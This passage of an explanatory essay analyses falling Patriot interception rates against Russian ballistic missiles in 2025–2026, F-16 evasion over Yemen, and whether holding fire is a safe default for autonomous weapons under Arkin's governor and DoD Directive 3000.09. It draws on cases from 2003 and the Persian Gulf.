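In the other 44 attacks, Ukraine intercepted 15 of what must have been roughly 100 missiles. A monthly rate of around 15 percent could therefore easily have occurred even if neither side had changed anything, and September's 6 percent is weaker evidence of a sudden change than it looks. But the rate was also low in October, when RUSI counts 14 interceptions from 78 launches up to the 24th and the Konrad Adenauer Foundation gives about 15 percent for the month. The rate probably did fall, but to nearer 15 percent than 6.

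The Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve (2025), a US watchdog for military aid to Ukraine, had already described a possible cause in August, reporting that Russian missiles could now change trajectory and maneuver and that Ukraine was struggling to use Patriot consistently against them. Ukraine shot down one of seven ballistic missiles (14 percent) on 28 June, and shot down or suppressed seven of 13 missiles (54 percent) on 9 July. The pooled rate of 40 percent obscures the difference between the two nights.

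That report mainly covers April to June. As early as May, Ukraine's air force spokesman said improved missiles made interception harder but not impossible, according to The War Zone's *Ukraine's Patriots Now Struggling To Intercept Enhanced Russian Ballistic Missiles*. The missiles could therefore maneuver months before September, yet Ukraine intercepted an unusually large share of them that summer. Maneuvering alone does not explain why the interception rate fell when it did, though Russia may have refined the maneuvers or programmed more missiles to use them.

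Ukraine's defense attaché confirmed in November that changed missile trajectories had reduced Patriot's success. *Ukraine works with RTX, Lockheed to update Patriot air defences* (Roaten, 2025) reports that the manufacturers were already working on a response. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation (2025) gives the same explanation for September but cites the Financial Times, so it is not independent confirmation.

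### What else can lower the rate

An interception rate combines several quantities. Let c be the share of missiles aimed at places that Patriot or a similar system covers, e the share of those that the crews fire at, k the number of interceptors they fire at each missile, and p the chance that one interceptor hits. If the interceptors succeed or fail independently,

rate = c × e × [1 − (1 − p)ᵏ].

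Only p measures how well the interceptor performs against the missile. *What Happened to Ukraine's Ballistic Missile Defense?*, an analyst's article in the newsletter Missile Matters, puts it at a reported 60 to 70 percent before the fall, so this example uses p = 0.65. If half the missiles head for covered places and the crews fire two interceptors at each, the overall rate is 44 percent. If Russia instead sends only 30 percent of its missiles to covered places, and the crews can fire at 80 percent of those with one interceptor each, the rate drops to 16 percent. The missile and the interceptor are the same in both cases, and the two results are close to the Konrad Adenauer Foundation's figures for August and October 2025.

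Such shifts are plausible. According to Missile Matters, Russia had started firing more ballistic missiles at targets near the front, where Ukraine rarely has Patriot. Crews that once launched two or three interceptors at each missile were probably down to one. But the interceptor shortage was already severe in August, so it may not explain the timing. Ukraine's figures included launches and interceptions but not attempted interceptions, so outsiders could not work out e or p.

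RUSI considers other explanations. Russia may be using a steeper flight path, which would make the missile arrive faster. The force available for turning grows with the square of speed, so a missile twice as fast can turn with four times the force. But the PAC-3 has succeeded in tests against much faster targets, so the older PAC-2, which Ukraine also uses, may be affected more. Russia may also have improved the six decoys that an Iskander can release. That would fit reports of a software upgrade, but RUSI found no concrete evidence for it.

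RUSI is least convinced that larger or better coordinated salvos caused the decline. Ukraine seems to intercept a higher share when Russia fires more Iskanders at once, and many of the places Iskanders hit were not under attack by other missiles at the time. But Russia may send its largest salvos at the best-defended cities, in which case Ukraine could intercept a higher share of them even if their size makes each missile harder to stop.

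### Ukraine's shortage of interceptors in 2026

By January 2026 the interception rate was back to nearly 40 percent. Welsch (2026), in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIII*, counts 76 ballistic missiles that month and suggests that a delivery of PAC-3s may have helped. The rate averaged 37 percent for the first quarter but fell to 17 percent in April. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation (2026) links the drop to the number of interceptors used in the conflict with Iran. Ukraine's defense ministry reported a rate of 40 percent for June (Euromaidan Press, *Year ago, Russia fired 28 ballistic missiles in month at Ukraine*, 2026) and 29 interceptions from 195 launches, or 15 percent, for July (The Kyiv Independent, *Ukraine intercepted 29 out of 195 Russian ballistic missiles in July*, 2026).

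Interceptor supply is a simpler explanation for both falls than better Russian missiles, which would require Ukraine to have learned to counter them by June and lost that ability by July. The Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve's *Operation Atlantic Resolve Including U.S. Government Activities Related to Ukraine* (2026) describes high interception rates against drones and cruise missiles from April to June, but significant shortages of munitions for intercepting ballistic missiles. Lockheed Martin made 600 PAC-3s in 2025, according to EUISS (2026), the European Union's security research institute. That is an average of 50 a month for all its customers, fewer than half the number of ballistic missiles that Russia fired at Ukraine in July.

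Russia took advantage of the shortage. *Why do Russian strikes on Kyiv become harder to intercept?* (Polishchuk, 2026) describes a July attack that was very likely the largest ballistic barrage on Kyiv of the war. Ukraine shot down 18 of the 41 missiles, which included 25 ballistic and ten hypersonic ones. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Russia launched 24 ballistic and four hypersonic missiles on the night of 5 August, and that all 28 hit. President Zelensky had warned days before that Ukraine had run out of interceptors.

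Soon afterwards, the air force stopped giving missile numbers in its reports. *Ukraine stops publishing Russian missile-attack data as interceptor shortage bites* (bne IntelliNews, 2026) quotes a source who called this a "security measure". Interception rates for the following months therefore depend on estimates of how many missiles Russia launched. The New Voice of Ukraine (2026), in *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months*, puts the number of ballistic and hypersonic missiles intercepted at eight in September, 11 in October and seven in November. A research group estimated 331 launches over 83 days, which gives an interception rate of 8 percent. *How can Ukraine defend against 190 ballistic missiles a month?* (Axe, 2026) gives a rate of 7 percent for October alone.

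This is about what we would expect from the supply of interceptors. Zelensky said that Ukraine was receiving 12 Patriot missiles a month. If crews fired them one at a time and each had a 65 percent chance of hitting, they would stop about eight of the roughly 120 incoming missiles each month, or 6.5 percent. The national rate would therefore be in single digits even if the PAC-3 worked as well against the new trajectories as it did against the old ones. The supply itself is in dispute. *Ukraine still lacks the Pentagon's approval for missiles against Russian ballistic strikes* (Zoria, 2026) reports that Kyiv was still waiting for batches in December, while NATO maintained that nothing was blocked.

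| Period | Intercepted | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023, Kyiv only | all of more than 30 | 100% | Defense One |
| August 2025 | not given | 37% or 44% | The Moscow Times; Konrad Adenauer Foundation |
| September 2025 | 3 of about 50 | 6% | The Moscow Times; Ukrinform |
| 1–24 October 2025 | 14 of 78 | 18% | RUSI |
| January 2026 | about 30 of 76 | 40% | Welsch |
| April 2026 | not given | 17% | Konrad Adenauer Foundation |
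| June 2026 | not given | 40% | Defense ministry, in Euromaidan Press |
| July 2026 | 29 of 195 | 15% | Defense ministry, in The Kyiv Independent |
| 5 August 2026 | 0 of 28 | 0% | Air force, in The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| September–November 2026 | 26 of an estimated 331 | 8% | The New Voice of Ukraine |

The rows do not all count the same things. Some include hypersonic missiles, and Welsch's database covers only attacks on civilian targets. Launch counts for the same month can also differ widely between sources. For July 2026, EUISS cites a New York Times figure of 126, while the ministry's figure is 195. With 29 interceptions, the lower count gives a rate of 23 percent instead of 15.

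### Why pooling the years misleads

According to RUSI, Russia fired 939 Iskanders and Kinzhals from September 2022 to 24 October 2025, and Ukraine intercepted 227 of them, or 24 percent. If these were a random sample, the true rate would lie between about 21 and 27 percent at 95 percent confidence. This estimate is far more precise than any that twelve Auto GCAS saves can support, but every 2026 rate in the table falls outside its range.

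The calculation assumes a fixed chance of interception, but the chance was not fixed. An interception rate applies to a particular period and depends on which missiles one side fires, how they fly and what they target, and on how many interceptors the other side fires and from where. When either side changes its tactics, the old rate may no longer apply. More data from earlier years would narrow the range without making it a better forecast.

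A good defense can even lower the national interception rate by leading the attacker to aim elsewhere. Suppose Patriot stops 80 percent of the missiles aimed at the cities it protects, and no other system stops any. If half of all missiles are aimed at those cities, the national rate is 40 percent. If Russia responds by aiming only a fifth of its missiles there, the rate falls to 16 percent, although the cities are as well protected as before and face fewer attacks. An interception rate also leaves out mistakes, such as when Patriot crews shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

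### The two F-16s over Yemen

On 27 March 2025, Lieutenant Colonel William Parks and Major Michael Blea flew F-16s in an American strike on missile factories in Yemen, part of which the Houthi movement controls. Both belonged to the 480th Fighter Squadron, as did the pilot whom Auto GCAS saved over the Mediterranean. Their job was to attack air defenses and draw attention away from the bombers. Air & Space Forces Magazine (2026) reconstructed the mission from interviews with the pilots and officials.

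The two men deliberately flew closer to the air defenses near the capital, and each fired a missile at them. The Houthi radars stopped transmitting, the bombers dropped their bombs, and the aircraft turned for home. But Houthi crews were still tracking the F-16s, probably by eye and with optical and infrared sensors. They switched on their radars only when they were ready to launch.

Parks had about 15 to 20 seconds of warning. He turned hard toward the first missile, a last resort meant to make it overshoot, and it passed under his left wing so closely that he heard it. Blea then dodged another, which he estimated passed 30 feet in front of his jet. Over 15 minutes, the Houthis fired six missiles at the two aircraft. The pilots kept maneuvering, released countermeasures and worked out together which way to go. The hard turns used so much fuel that the pilots might not have reached their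 base, so a tanker crew flew toward the danger to refuel them.

Auto GCAS took over about seven seconds before the student's jet in Arizona would have hit the ground. The Yemen pilots had fifteen seconds, but their decision was harder. The best direction to fly depended on where the missile was and how it was moving, and a turn that defeated one missile could leave the aircraft slower when the next arrived. Auto GCAS can return control to the pilot after a roll and a pull-up, because the ground is no longer a threat. Parks and Blea were in danger until they were out of the missiles' range, and even then they needed fuel.

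A computer might have chosen and flown the turns better than a person, since it reacts faster and does not tire, but it would still have needed to know about the missiles. The magazine reports that US forces never fully worked out how the Houthi air defenses found their targets. Restrictions on flying over neighboring countries had also made some American routes predictable. An onboard monitor could not have corrected either problem in the last 15 seconds.

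Skill and training clearly mattered, but so did luck. At 250 m/s, an F-16 covers 30 feet in less than 0.04 seconds, so a tiny difference in timing could have put Blea's jet in the missile's path. The Houthis had at least one kind of missile that can explode near its target without hitting it. The magazine does not identify the missile that passed Blea or explain why it did no damage.

Six misses are also weak evidence that the tactics were reliable. If each missile independently had a 30 percent chance of hitting, both pilots would still escape all six 12 percent of the time. At 95 percent confidence, the record rules out only hit rates above 39 percent. The Houthis also saw what the pilots did and could change when they fired, so the next crew might do worse.

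### When a pull-up exposes the aircraft

A pull-up can lift an aircraft into a radar's view even where there is no ridge to hide behind, because the curve of the earth also hides low aircraft. Over flat ground, the greatest distance at which a radar can see an aircraft is roughly

4.12 × (√h + √a) kilometers,

where h is the height of the aircraft and a the height of the antenna, both in meters. With an antenna at 10 meters, an aircraft at 100 meters is visible from 54 kilometers. At 500 meters it is visible from 105 kilometers, so a short climb roughly doubles the distance.

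The climb can also slow the aircraft. If the engine only balances air resistance, an aircraft that gains 1,000 meters slows from 250 to about 207 m/s. The maximum turning force from the wings depends on the square of speed, so it falls by about 30 percent. The climb thus makes the aircraft easier to see and less able to dodge. But a pilot who dives or turns hard at low level to escape a missile may fly into a hillside.

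Suppose that near a missile battery, an aircraft has a 5 percent chance of being shot down if it stays low and a 25 percent chance if it pulls up. Let r be the probability that it would hit the ground if it didn't pull up. Its chance of survival is 0.95 × (1 − r) if it stays low and 0.75 if it pulls up, so pulling up is better only when r is above about 21 percent. Without the battery, a harmless pull-up would be worthwhile even if r were 1 percent.

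Auto GCAS can still be a good idea in combat, because it acts so late that r will normally be well above 21 percent. A pilot watching a missile at night is also distracted in a way that can lead to flying into the ground. But a small increase in unnecessary recoveries, for example from a false satellite position, would matter much more under fire than in training.

A system that dodged missiles automatically could check each possible turn against a terrain map, just as it could avoid both a hill and a wingman. Close to the ground, though, the terrain might rule out most turns, and an enemy with the same map could predict which ones remained.

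### Physical limits and fresh records

An enemy can change tactics quickly, but only within physical limits. The Iskander-M has an official range of 500 kilometers, and it gives up some of that range when it flies a steeper path. On a simple parabola with peak height H and range R, the angle of descent satisfies tan(angle) = 4H/R. A missile that covers 500 kilometers and peaks at 50 comes down at about 22 degrees. RUSI cites a 2017 exercise in which an Iskander reportedly rose to 100 kilometers on the way to a target 140 kilometers away, which gives about 71 degrees. Air resistance and steering change these angles, but the tradeoff remains, so Russia can use steep descents only against targets fairly close to the launcher, and defenders can work out which cities those are.

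Such limits also helped pilots over Yemen. The Houthis could choose when to ambush them, but the pilots could survive by dodging until they were out of the missiles' range, much as a target in the pursuit models can outlast its pursuer.

Success rates are still useful if users treat them as descriptions of the recent past. In the summer of 2025, Ukraine intercepted nothing in 72 percent of attacks. If that pattern continued and attacks were independent, the chance of ten in a row without an interception would be only about 4 percent. At 12 attacks a month, such a run would take about 25 days and would be a clear warning that interception had become less successful. The crews could learn sooner, because they know which missiles they fired at, how many interceptors they used and often how each one missed. Missile Matters expects manufacturers on both sides to study the same engagements, so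 an improvement may not last long either.

Even a defense with a low average interception rate can complicate an attacker's plans. RUSI found that Ukraine stopped none of the missiles in 273 of 345 attacks but all or most of them in 18. A planner who needs to destroy a particular target on the first night of a war can't rely on the average and may have to hold back missiles for a second attempt. RUSI thinks this would matter more to Russia in a war with NATO than in Ukraine, where it has had time to attack the same target again.

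## Whether holding fire is a safe fallback

Auto GCAS's roll and pull-up is a safe fallback because an aircraft climbing away from the ground won't hit it. For a weapon that selects its own targets, the usual proposed fallback is to hold fire and ask a person. Engineers could verify that response more easily than a 5 g pull-up, but holding fire doesn't always leave the defenders safe.

According to Hobbs and colleagues, a recovery must stay within the safety limits throughout and end in what they call a backup set, a group of states in which the vehicle can remain safe indefinitely. A car can stop, an airplane can circle, and a spacecraft can settle into a safe orbit. A weapon can likewise avoid attacking the wrong target indefinitely by holding fire. But if the limits also require the people it defends to survive, holding fire belongs to the backup set only while nobody is attacking them.

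### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed an early design of this kind in *Governing Lethal Behavior* (2007). He called it an ethical governor, after the device that kept steam engines from running too fast. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon, and it permits fire only if

no prohibition applies, and at least one obligation to attack applies.

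The governor suppresses the attack unless both conditions hold. If they do, another routine looks for the weapon and aim point that would do the least harm to civilians, and it withholds fire if even that harm is out of proportion to the target's military value. In one simulated test, a drone found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery. The fighters were legitimate targets, but the governor held fire because a prohibition protected the cemetery.

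Holding fire is the simplest possible backup in runtime assurance. Arkin argued that robots can be more cautious than soldiers because they don't need to protect themselves. That argument holds for a drone on its own, but not for a weapon that protects a crew.

Hobbs and Li argue that designing an ethical AI may be practically impossible, though people can design one with ethical use in mind. The governor partly avoids this difficulty, because the software that proposes attacks does not have to be ethical. But the governor still depends on targets being identified correctly. If its data label a farmer as a fighter, it can apply every rule correctly and still permit an attack that kills him. Auto GCAS has no identification step, because it treats all ground as a hazard.

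### What Directive 3000.09 requires

US policy includes a similar fallback. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires a weapon to complete its attack within limits on time, area and other conditions that match what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement". The directive also requires testing that gives "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures".

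Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a case that would test this rule. A brigade sends a drone swarm against a formation of tanks that was spotted 20 minutes earlier and has since scattered. A tank moving at 10 m/s could now be anywhere within 12 kilometers of where it was spotted, an area of about 450 square kilometers. According to the article, it is uncertain whether the swarm may search for the individual tanks. On a cautious reading, the swarm should stop or ask, and if the enemy is jamming its radio, it can only stop. An enemy who knows this can end the attack by jamming.

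The rule also depends on the weapon detecting that it has left its limits. If the weapon classifies a friend as an enemy with high confidence, within the permitted area and time, the rule would not stop it from firing.

The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every shot. An American colonel said in 2021 that it did, but *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, says he "is simply wrong". Just Security reports that American diplomats described this standard in 2016 as deliberately vague, because the right level of judgment varies with circumstances.

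Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. Supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks" don't need these approvals, provided they select equipment and not people as targets. According to Breaking Defense, the 2023 revision extended this exemption to systems that defend uncrewed vehicles. The review is therefore lighter where delay is most dangerous. An approved weapon needs a new review if the enemy's expected countermeasures change substantially, which is sensible given how quickly interception rates changed in Ukraine.

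In the original 2012 directive, the Department of Defense required measures to "ensure" that weapons worked against adaptive adversaries. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted that version, calls the new wording "a softer requirement". It is also more realistic, because no test can ensure success against an enemy who has not yet chosen tactics. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that the revision dropped "human" before "operator". This probably matters little, because the directive still defines an operator as a person.

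### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The defense act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to report waivers of the directive to Congress, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered that the directive be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year. The 90-day deadline passed in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update.

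*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft law that would make the fallback more explicit. It would require fail-safes that allow manual control and a way for operators to intervene in an attack or end it. It would also create a record of failures and near misses, which would help show how often holding fire would have prevented a mistake. The Pentagon's operational test office would have to check performance against adaptive adversaries, although the administration had proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds. The draft's prospects in the full Congress were uncertain.

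Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has meanwhile pressed officials in the other direction. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo dated 5 November that tells them to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone capabilities as a "risk of inaction". The memo concerns approvals, not decisions to fire, but its reasoning also applies to a weapon that holds fire while a drone approaches.

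### Patriot in 2003

Patriot's mistakes during the invasion of Iraq show how hard it can be to hold fire. On the night of 22–23 March 2003, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait and killed both crew members. An inquiry by Britain's Ministry of Defence, whose findings were published in 2004, found that Patriot had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria were broad because they had to cover many types of missile from around the world.

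Other safeguards failed too. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, was probably not working, and the battery lacked the codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted identification mode. Some of the battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew could not easily compare what they saw with the wider air picture.

The crew had about a minute to decide, and they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed. Holding fire would therefore probably have saved the aircraft, but human review did not save it, and the crew had little information beyond Patriot's own label.

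Two days later, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar that had locked on to him, but nobody was hurt. On 2 April, a Patriot battery misidentified a US Navy Hornet as a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing Lieutenant Nathan White. According to Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), the launchers had been on standby as a precaution. When the supposed missile appeared, an officer ordered the crew to make the launchers ready. The officer did not order them to fire, but Patriot was still in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

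In *Patriot System Performance* (2005), the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported poor identification of friendly aircraft, too little information exchange between air defense units, and largely automatic operation suited to heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, however, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriot faced only nine ballistic missiles.

With so many friendly aircraft and so few missiles, a large share of alarms can be false even if the classifier is very accurate. If it mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, there would be about four false alarms alongside nine real ones. At one in 1,000, there would be 41 false alarms, and only 18 percent of all alarms would be real. These figures are illustrative, because not every sortie passed near a battery. But the batteries actually engaged nine missiles and shot down two friendly aircraft, so two of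 the eleven engagements, or 18 percent, were against friends.

The board recommended that operators have more involvement and control. That takes time, and a missile flying at 1,500 m/s covers 15 kilometers while an operator spends ten seconds checking a track. A complete ban on firing would have been worse still, because Patriot engaged all nine missiles, and the board judged eight of the engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how many real missiles the later restrictions might let through.

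Allowing automatic fire only against ballistic missiles would not have saved White, because Patriot misclassified his aircraft as one. A restriction based on target type fails whenever the system gets the type wrong.

### A surveillance drone and a ship

A surveillance drone can usually wait without serious harm. If its software can't classify a truck with confidence, the drone can circle, keep watching and refer the decision to an operator. The truck may escape, but a later flight may find it again. Hobbs and Li consider human approval of each action most suitable where there are long periods between decisions. Some customers already choose this arrangement for armed drones. Just Security reports that Anduril's Altius can carry out a whole mission by itself, but an operator reportedly makes the final decision to attack. Waiting is more dangerous if the truck is about to attack friendly troops.

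A ship under missile attack may have less than a minute to respond. An antenna 20 meters above the sea can first detect a missile flying at 5 meters when it is about 28 kilometers away, according to the radar horizon formula. From there, the missile reaches the ship in 92 seconds at 300 m/s, or 31 seconds at 900 m/s. If the ship has time for two independent attempts to shoot it down, each with a 70 percent chance of success, the missile has a 9 percent chance of getting through. If checking the missile's identity uses up the time for one attempt, that chance rises to 30 percent.

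Whether the ship should fire at an uncertain contact depends on what else the contact could be. Let q be the probability that it is hostile, N the average number of people it would kill if the ship held fire, p the share of those deaths that firing would prevent, and M the number of people whom a mistaken shot would kill. Firing reduces the expected number of deaths if

q > M/(M + pN).

With N = 30 and p = 0.7, the ship should fire at a contact that might be a friendly two-seat fighter if q is above about 9 percent. If the contact might be an airliner with 290 people aboard, q must be above 93 percent. This calculation counts only deaths and leaves out the law of war, which requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target. An enemy can also manipulate the estimate of q, for example by sending a missile along an airliner's route.

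The crews of two American warships in the Persian Gulf made opposite mistakes. In May 1987, an Iraqi jet hit the USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The crew had not fired at either missile, and the ship's automatic gun was not set to engage them. In July 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The crew believed a fighter was descending toward them, although the ship's combat system had recorded the aircraft climbing.

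### When the backup has to finish the task

A recovery controller soon hands control back, while a reversionary controller has to finish the task. This difference explains much of the contrast between the drone and the ship. Holding fire can work as a recovery controller for the drone because the situation has changed little when the operator takes back control. It works less well for the ship because the missile is several kilometers closer by then.

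The ship therefore needs a simpler way to keep defending itself. It could, for instance, use only a short-range gun that fires only at objects flying fast, very low and straight toward it. Airliners don't fly like that, so this rule could replace most of the identification process. Patriot's rule about motion failed because it was broad enough that a returning Tornado could also meet it.

Commanders can make a simple rule more reliable by keeping friendly aircraft out of certain areas. The weapon then has something like Auto GCAS's map, showing zones where any contact is probably hostile. But a pilot with damaged navigation equipment may stray into one of these zones, and an enemy who learns the routes reserved for friendly aircraft can use them.

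A ship can respond to an uncertain contact without shooting at it, by releasing decoys, jamming a missile's radar or turning. A Patriot crew that suspects an anti-radiation missile can switch off its own radar, which would have spared the Tornado but left a gap in the defenses. Directive 3000.09 exempts autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment from senior review if they comply with the Pentagon's separate rules for such weapons. These responses are better fallbacks than waiting because they can reduce the danger without killing anyone aboard the contact, though they may not stop a missile and can interfere with friendly forces.

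### Who should choose the default

The main argument for holding fire by default is that nobody can undo a wrongful attack, while a crew that has waited can sometimes still fire a few seconds later. Software errors can also recur across batteries, because a faulty rule in one is probably present in every battery that runs the same version. Human Rights Watch wants national law and an international treaty to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others, which would take part of the decision away from individual commanders.

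Opponents of a universal default reply that the deaths on the Stark were irreversible too. On this view, commanders should choose the default because they know whether an attack is likely and which friendly aircraft are nearby. Air defense units already work this way. Under "weapons free", crews may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at contacts they have identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold" only in self-defense or on a specific order. Whether crews may fire at an unidentified aircraft can therefore change from day to day. Directive 3000.09 is closer to this position, since its limits refer to the intentions of commanders and operators.

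Holding fire is the better default when waiting keeps the option to fire open, as it does with most surveillance drones and many planned attacks. There is a stronger case for leaving the choice to commanders in last-ditch defense, but the Hornet's loss shows that a precaution can fail when the launchers and the firing mode have separate settings. Permission for automatic fire should therefore expire unless someone renews it, and one control should govern the whole weapon.

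Runtime assurance could enforce such a permission. Like the limits on AI pilots, the permission would depend on things the system can measure about itself, such as the time, its position and the direction its launcher points. A monitor could reliably block a shot outside the permitted hours or sector. Within those limits, it would still need another way to tell an enemy missile from a friendly aircraft whose pilot is lost.
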